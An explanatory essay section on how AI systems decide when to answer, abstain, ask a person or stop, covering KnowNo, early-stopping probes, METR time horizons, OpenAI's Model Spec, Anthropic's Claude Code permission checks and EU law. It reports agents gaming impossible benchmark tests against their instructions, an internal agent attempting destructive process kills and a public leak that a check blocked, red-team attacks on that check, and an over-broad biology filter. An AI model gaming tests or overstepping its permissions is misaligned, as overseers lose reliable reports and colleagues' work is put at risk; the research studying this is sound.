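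### Robots that ask for help

The stopping rule needs an estimate of *p*. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for deciding when to ask without trusting the model's own estimate. A language model proposes several next actions and scores each one, and the robot keeps every action that scores above a cutoff. If only one is left, the robot carries it out, and if several are left, it asks a person to choose. For example, if there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the table, a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave should ask which one.

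The cutoff comes from conformal prediction, the family of methods that includes conformal risk control. Designers collect example tasks with known right actions and set the cutoff low enough to keep the right action in, say, 95% of them. The same rate then holds on average for new tasks, if they resemble the examples.

A guarantee for each step isn't enough for a task with many steps. If the robot kept the right action among its options 95% of the time at each of ten steps, and the steps were independent, it would do so at all ten only about 60% of the time. KnowNo therefore scores each example task by the lowest score that the right action received at any step, so the 95% guarantee applies to the whole task.

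The guarantee assumes that the person chooses correctly when asked. It also doesn't limit how often the robot asks. If the model's scores don't separate right actions from wrong ones, the robot can meet the guarantee only by asking about nearly everything.

### Stopping partway through an answer

A language model that works through a mathematics problem also takes many steps, but the worst they can lead to is wasted computation and a wrong answer. Davidov and colleagues give a right answer a value of 1, a wrong answer 0 and stopping a value *r* in between, which might represent passing the problem to a stronger model. The model stops as soon as

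$$P(\text{final answer correct} \mid \text{text so far}) < r$$

A small probe estimates this probability from the model's internal activity after every token. The researchers train the probe on finished solutions, labelling every point in each one by whether the final answer was right.

They tested the method on two small models and compared it with methods that decide whether to give up either before the model starts or at a fixed point early in the solution. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Phi-3 got 16% right when it finished every problem. When it finished only 10% of them, it got 64% of those right, compared with 34% for the best alternative. A Qwen model got 43% right when it finished every problem and 91% when it finished only 10%, compared with 75% for the best alternative. But finishing so few problems meant that Phi-3 gave only about six right answers per 100 problems,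 instead of 16.

The method needs part of a solution before it can assess it, so it saves less computation than deciding at the start. But when the models abandoned 90% of the problems, it saved 92% to 95% as many tokens as deciding at the start. Raising *r* makes a model abandon more problems. In these tests, it also raised the model's accuracy on the problems it finished, although the paper says at one point that a lower *r* does this.

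If the probe's estimates were perfect, this rule would always do at least as well as deciding at the start, but it could still stop too soon. Suppose *r* is 0.5 and the chance of success is now 45%, but a few more lines will show whether it is really 80% or 10%, with equal probability. Stopping now earns 0.5. Reading on, and stopping only if the chance turns out to be 10%, earns 0.65 on average. Davidov and colleagues call this the "option value of waiting". As with the search for a seat before cancelling a flight, a little more information can show that an attempt is worth finishing when it had seemed not to be.

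The same method also worked for avoiding toxic replies instead of wrong ones. In the test, the model produced no toxic replies after abandoning 30% of all replies, while the best alternative had to abandon 60% to do the same. The method can therefore prevent some harmful outputs too, as long as a probe can predict them partway through the reply.

### Pressure to finish

Developers usually train and compare agents on tests that count only finished tasks. Like accuracy scores for factual questions, these tests never reward giving up. *Designing for Doubt* describes several examples. AgentBench checks whether a database ends up in the right state, so an agent that guessed a record number correctly scores the same as one that looked it up. WebArena limits the number of steps, so an agent that stops to check may run out. Kapoor and colleagues noted that tests of web agents give a zero both to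 an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

A badly designed test can also reward doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty replies scored 38% on τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, and beat GPT-4o.

A more direct way to measure the pressure to finish is to give agents tasks they can't honestly complete. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in two programming benchmarks to contradict the written task descriptions, and told the agents to follow the descriptions. An agent could therefore pass the altered tests only by violating its instructions, and the right response was to report the problem.

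On one altered version of SWE-bench, which uses real software projects, GPT-5 passed 54% of the impossible tasks and o3 passed 49%. The researchers then let an agent that found an error in a task submit a set phrase, which flagged the task for a person and ended the run. GPT-5's rate fell to 9% and o3's to 12%, while performance on the original tasks fell relatively little. The option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1, so it isn't enough for every model.

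It isn't clear which part of the change mattered most. The option made failure an acceptable result, but it also gave the agent exact words for reporting it. Supplying exact words had a large effect on abstention in Moon's experiments with factual questions. Flagging a task also ended the run, which may have helped because the agent then had no more reports of failed tests to respond to.

Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average success rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the pass rate on impossible tasks, where every pass is a false solution, from 33% to 38%. If one task in ten were impossible, this would add 27 real solutions and five false ones per 1,000 tasks. The change would be worthwhile unless a false solution did more than about five times as much harm as a real one did good.

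Instructions had a much larger effect on simple tasks than on realistic ones. On short programming puzzles, telling GPT-5 to stop and explain any flawed test cut its pass rate on impossible tasks from 92% to 1%. On SWE-bench tasks, similar wording cut it only from 66% to 54%. A rule that an agent must fail a task rather than break an instruction may work in a small test but not in a large project. Other language models that reviewed the agents' work also caught fewer of the false solutions on SWE-bench (42% to 65%) than on the puzzles (86% to 89%). All these figures come from 2025 models.

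### How reliable does an agent have to be?

The best-known measure of agents' abilities is the *50% time horizon* from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an agent is expected to complete half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers time people on each task, run the agent on it six times, and fit a curve relating the agent's success rate to task length. They also report an 80% horizon.

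The two can be far apart. For GPT-5, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to figures quoted by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. A curve of the usual shape through those two points gives a length for any other success rate:

| Required chance of success | Longest task worth attempting |
|---|---|
| 40% (failure does 50 points of damage) | About 3 hours 45 minutes |
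| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 91% (failure does 900 points of damage) | About 8 minutes |
| 99% | About 30 seconds |

The same agent can therefore be ready for a task of several hours or only several minutes, depending on what happens if it fails. The lower rows are rough estimates. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzes 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30. An agent's success rate would then change little over that range, so the data can't show precisely where it crosses 91%.

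Newer models have much longer horizons, but METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A long 50% horizon is most useful when failures are easy to detect and discard.

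An agent with a 50% success rate may also succeed every time on some tasks and never on others. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, and could recognise and decline the tasks it always failed, it would attempt two thirds of all the tasks and succeed on 75% of those it attempted. Trying again would help only with the mixed third.

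Success on METR's well-specified tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style estimates for the same models. The METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived these estimates from a general index of AI capability instead of METR's own measurements, so part of the gap may come from the conversion.

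Agents' success also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's own researchers use coding agents. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents complete 79% of checks on training runs, 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, and about 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). If an agent needs a 40% chance of success, as in the first row of the table, it should attempt the checks and the research tasks but leave the inference code to people, unless it can tell in advance which attempts will work.

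## Who decides how often a system may be wrong or silent?

Benchmark makers, developers, firms that build products on a model, users and lawmakers can all change how often a system is wrong or silent, and one party can often undo another's choice.

| Party | Instrument | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark makers | The penalty for a wrong answer | AA-Omniscience deducts one point, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure |
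| Developers | Training, published rules, filters, default settings | OpenAI ranks no answer above a wrong answer |
| Deploying firms | Standing instructions, company-wide settings | A company chooses one permission mode for all its engineers |
| Users | Instructions, permissions | A programmer lets an agent run any Python program without asking |
| Lawmakers | Duties, minimum accuracy, disclosure | The EU makes sellers of high-risk systems declare their accuracy |

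Benchmark makers choose a penalty for wrong answers without knowing who will rely on the answers. As Kalai and colleagues point out, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing a lift's weight limit, so one penalty can't suit both. A developer who trains a model to do well on a test may still apply that test's threshold for answering to every user.

### OpenAI's ranking of answers

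OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer (OpenAI, 2025). Kalai and colleagues cite a shorter ranking (right answer, no answer, wrong answer) and call it vague.

OpenAI's ranking doesn't specify how much worse each outcome is than the one before. Suppose a model is 60% sure of an answer. A confident right answer earns 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.6 and no answer 0. Wrong answers score differently in each row below, but all three fit the ranking.

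| Hedged wrong answer | Confident wrong answer | Average if confident | Average if hedged | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Answer confidently |
| −0.5 | −3 | −0.60 | 0.16 | Answer with a hedge |
| −2 | −3 | −0.60 | −0.44 | Don't answer |

The last two rows differ only in how much harm a hedged wrong answer does. If people check an answer that begins with "I think", the hedge prevents most of the harm, and the model should give its best guess. If they ignore the hedge, the model should abstain.

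OpenAI's examples settle some cases that the ranking leaves open. On a hard competition problem, a response has only "minor issues" if the model tries several approaches and then says it couldn't solve the problem, but it breaks the rules if the model calls the problem too hard without trying. When a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle, the model should ask for the name on the label. Guessing that the pill is ibuprofen and replying only "I can't answer that" both break the rules. OpenAI also wants clearer warnings when a mistake could cost the user money or cause physical harm.

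The model should express doubt in words such as "I believe" and give percentages only if the user or developer asks for them. This sounds natural, but it makes it harder for users to apply their own threshold. Someone who needs to be 80% sure can't tell whether "I believe" means 60% or 90%.

### Who can override the rules

The Spec gives each rule a level of authority. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the levels adopted in September 2025, from strongest to weakest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation. The advice on uncertainty, including the ranking of answers, is only a guideline, so a company that builds a quiz game on the model can tell it to always guess.

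OpenAI's rule against lying has user-level authority, one step above a guideline, and explicit instructions can override it. In one example, a developer has built a chatbot called Fred on GPT-4 and doesn't want users to know which model it uses. When a user asks whether Fred runs on GPT-4, the approved reply is that Fred isn't sure.

The model may also claim not to know something in order to protect dangerous information. If someone describes a procedure for making a chemical weapon and asks whether it has any use, OpenAI's approved reply is that the model isn't aware of any, because a refusal could confirm that the procedure works. Users therefore can't always tell whether "I'm not sure" reflects low confidence, protects a developer's secret or stands in for a refusal. Anyone who counts such replies as abstentions would also misjudge how well the model detects gaps in its knowledge.

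OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty still includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with an earlier one and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. Guidelines are still weak defaults that context can override.

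These rules describe the behaviour OpenAI wants, which its models don't always show. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A published rule at least lets outsiders tell whether a model is failing to follow its instructions or following instructions they dislike.

### When a model should ask, pause or fail

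The October 2025 Spec tells a model to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the trouble of asking. Before asking, the model should look for the missing information, for example in the user's files or on the web. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume Rochester, New York, and mention the assumption, because a wrong guess wastes only a few seconds of the user's time. Before a sensitive or irreversible action, the model should explain what it will send and to whom.

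OpenAI also says the model should announce steps that a request clearly requires but need not wait for approval. It should ask before taking steps that go beyond the request. This reduces the number of questions, but the model has to judge correctly what the user has authorised. Most of the examined mistakes by the automatic check in Claude Code were errors in that judgment.

The October 2026 revision moved a rule that models should limit and disclose the side effects of their actions from root level, where users couldn't override it, to user level, where they can. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports Claude Opus's assessment that users could already do this. However, the side effects may harm people other than the user who waives the rule.

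Other new rules limit what a model may do to finish a task. It must not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step, and it must support human attempts to correct it or shut it down. If a user appears to be making a mistake, the model should warn them and let them decide.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies more on judgment, guided by explanations, than on ranked rules. It asks Claude to be calibrated about its confidence and treats needless refusals as a downside. Claude should decide whether to refuse by imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message. It should refuse some tasks even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, because they are so dangerous, but some tasks are harmless enough to do even if most senders have bad intentions.

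Under Chow's rule, refusing a request that one sender in a million would misuse implies that helping a misuser is about a million times as bad as turning away a legitimate user. Helping when most senders have bad intentions implies that helping a misuser is less bad than turning away a legitimate user. The constitution leaves Claude to decide where each request falls between these two cases.

The constitution recommends that agents pause for human confirmation just before a destructive action, when the pause is most likely to be worth the delay. It also says it is better for an agent to report that it can't do a task as specified than to undermine a safeguard to finish it. When Claude's aims conflict, it should generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight.

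Microsoft takes a similar position in a draft code for its own models, published on 14 September 2026. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that a model must fail a task rather than work around a rule, and that human control ranks above finishing the task. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, describes the code as a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). Microsoft intends the 37-page draft to guide development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so nobody can say how well a model trained on it would obey it.

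### A default that users had already changed

Many users of Claude Code found its approval prompts too strict. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rules for allowing commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

Most of these rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any command at all, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. Anthropic considers the two kinds of rule essentially equivalent, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. Since the second kind looks narrower, some users may have given up nearly all their protection without intending to.

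Defaults still mattered, since only a quarter of sessions started with prompts switched off. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making its automatic check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Users who had set a different default kept it. Large organisations had to opt in at first, to give their administrators time to review the change. In late October, Anthropic said it would extend the new default to most of its Claude apps.

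The company also limited users' own rules. While the automatic check is on, Claude Code ignores any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary programs but still follows narrower ones. The check never approves certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside site, even if the user asks. An organisation can add other actions that the check must never approve.

Users can get round all of this by switching to another mode, where their old rules apply again, or by running the command themselves. Administrators can choose the default for a whole organisation or turn the automatic check off. None of these parties therefore has complete control of the threshold.

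A developer can also move the threshold for everyone at once by updating the check, and few users would notice the change, let alone choose it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the check with artificial examples of dangerous behaviour, and Anthropic then gave the check more information about the user's project. On new attacks, the updated check caught about half of those the old version missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old version caught.

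There is a good argument for Anthropic's new default, since the paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands under the old one. But the company also benefits commercially when agents do more work without interruption. It reports that business users who chose the automatic check complete about 25% more code changes, though they may differ from other users in other ways.

An AI system's mistake can harm people other than its user. In one session inside Anthropic, an AI agent tried to stop processes on about 2,000 groups of running programs and prepared deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. In another, it tried to publish an internal report on a public site after an upload failed. An automatic check blocked both actions. Without it, an engineer who had switched off approval prompts to save time could have destroyed colleagues' work.

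### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and sellers must state in the instructions for use what that level is and how they measure it. The article sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't explicitly require sellers to declare coverage, so a declared accuracy of 95% could describe a system that declines half its cases.

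Article 14 requires sellers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. For systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or other biometric data, two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule makes deferral to humans a legal requirement, regardless of the system's confidence in the match.

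Under the original law, most of these duties would start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, would start a year later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. An ordinary chatbot that answers factual questions doesn't count as high-risk, so neither article sets its threshold.

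Regulators of medical devices use more specific limits. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2020 guidance on home blood glucose meters recommends that 95% of readings fall within 15% of a laboratory result, and 99% within 20%. Such a limit suits a device that does one job and whose errors are easy to measure.

The same agency has authorised AI systems that make a diagnosis without a doctor. The first, in 2018, was IDx-DR, which looks for eye disease in people with diabetes. Under minimums set before its trial, the system had to detect more than 85% of patients with the disease and clear more than 82.5% of those without it. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports rates of 87.2% and 90.7%.

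The trial also measured coverage. IDx-DR returned a result for about 96% of the patients who had a reference diagnosis, and rejected the other patients' images. If the trial hadn't measured coverage, the developer could have met both minimums by having the system reject every difficult image. A general chatbot is much harder to regulate this way, because no single set of patients or questions represents its uses.

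### When the party choosing does not pay

Chow's rule gives the best threshold for someone who receives the full benefit of a right answer and bears the full harm of a wrong one. Most of the parties here don't. Let *v* be a party's share of the benefit, *e* its share of the harm and *L* the full error penalty. The party gains by answering when *vp* is greater than *eL*(1 − *p*), so it will prefer the threshold

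$$t = \frac{eL}{v + eL}$$

With an error penalty of 3, the right threshold for everyone together is 75%:

| Share of the benefit | Share of the harm | Threshold the party prefers |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 75% |
| All | One tenth | 23% |
| One tenth | All | 97% |
| One tenth | One tenth | 75% |

The engineer who switches off the prompts is close to the second row, getting most of the benefit and bearing little of the harm. A developer may be close to the third if newspapers and courts blame it for every harmful answer but nobody notices the useful answers it withholds. In the last row, a party with a small stake still chooses well because it has equal shares of the benefit and the harm. A bad threshold can therefore be corrected by giving the choice to someone else or by changing the current chooser's shares, for example through liability for errors.

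### Should developers, users or the public choose?

A fixed minimum set by developers protects people who have no say in a conversation. A user can accept the risk of a wrong film date, but can't accept the risk of a poisoning on the victim's behalf. Developers can also see patterns across millions of conversations that no single user can, and they can apply a rule immediately. OpenAI's root rules and the actions that Anthropic's check never approves both work this way.

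A developer's incentives can push such a minimum too high or too low. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter, biologists lost much of the model's value, while the company avoided both a delay and a possible disaster. A developer that earns more when its agents run longer is tempted to restrict them too little. Outsiders can't easily tell which incentive prevailed unless the developer publishes both the harm it prevented and the legitimate work it blocked.

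The case for adjustable thresholds is that users know their own situation. A novelist may want a guess about a historical detail that a lawyer would want the model to withhold. OpenAI wrote in February 2025 that users and developers could override most of the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a political reason for sharing control, arguing against AI that only a few people control or benefit from. Adjustment works best when the person who changes the threshold also lives with the consequences.

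A deploying firm often bears only part of the cost of an error. In the insurance claims example, an error costs 1,000 and a review costs 20, so asking a human is justified when the human is at least two percentage points more likely to be right. If the harm falls on the claimant, and the insurer bears only 100 of the 1,000, through complaints and lost customers, the insurer will ask only when the human's advantage is above 20 points. It will therefore let the system decide when the system has an 80% chance of being right and the human 95%, even though a review would be worth much more than it costs.

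Letting the claimant choose wouldn't solve this either. A claimant who pays nothing for reviews would ask for one every time, even when the human is no more accurate than the system. A fee would discourage needless requests but could exclude people who can't afford it. If the insurer had to compensate claimants for the full harm from its mistakes, it would keep the choice and have a reason to choose well, provided claimants can discover and prove those mistakes.

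Public rules with disclosure let the people affected take part in making them, at least through their representatives. Asking for the public's views is a weaker version of this. OpenAI made several changes to the Spec in September 2025 after a public consultation, but it still chose which suggestions to accept. But public rules take years to agree on, as the AI Act's dates show, and one error limit can't suit both a novelist and a lawyer. Disclosure helps only people who can understand the figures and go elsewhere, which a job applicant usually can't.

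The case for a public rule is strongest when neither the developer nor the user has the right incentives. Suppose a chatbot company has to decide when to report a user to the police. In a year, it reviews the accounts of 1,000 people who have written about violence, ten of whom are planning an attack. A strict rule, which requires signs of an imminent attack, reports 20 people, including four of the ten. A looser rule reports 300, including eight of the ten. The looser rule therefore reports four more people who are planning attacks and 276 more who aren't, or 69 for each additional would-be attacker.

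Users can't sensibly set that threshold, because an attacker would choose never to be reported. Possible victims would want a low threshold, while people who write violent fiction or confide angry thoughts would want a high one. The company doesn't suffer the violence or the police visit, though it may face lawsuits or lose users over either. It could also lower the threshold after a widely reported attack and raise it again after a widely reported false alarm, even if the underlying risks hadn't changed.

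A legislature could weigh those interests openly and set the threshold, with a court or regulator to hear complaints. It could also require companies to publish how many people they reported and how many of those reports proved justified. Those figures would show whether a rule produces too many false alarms, but they would reveal little about attackers the companies never reported.
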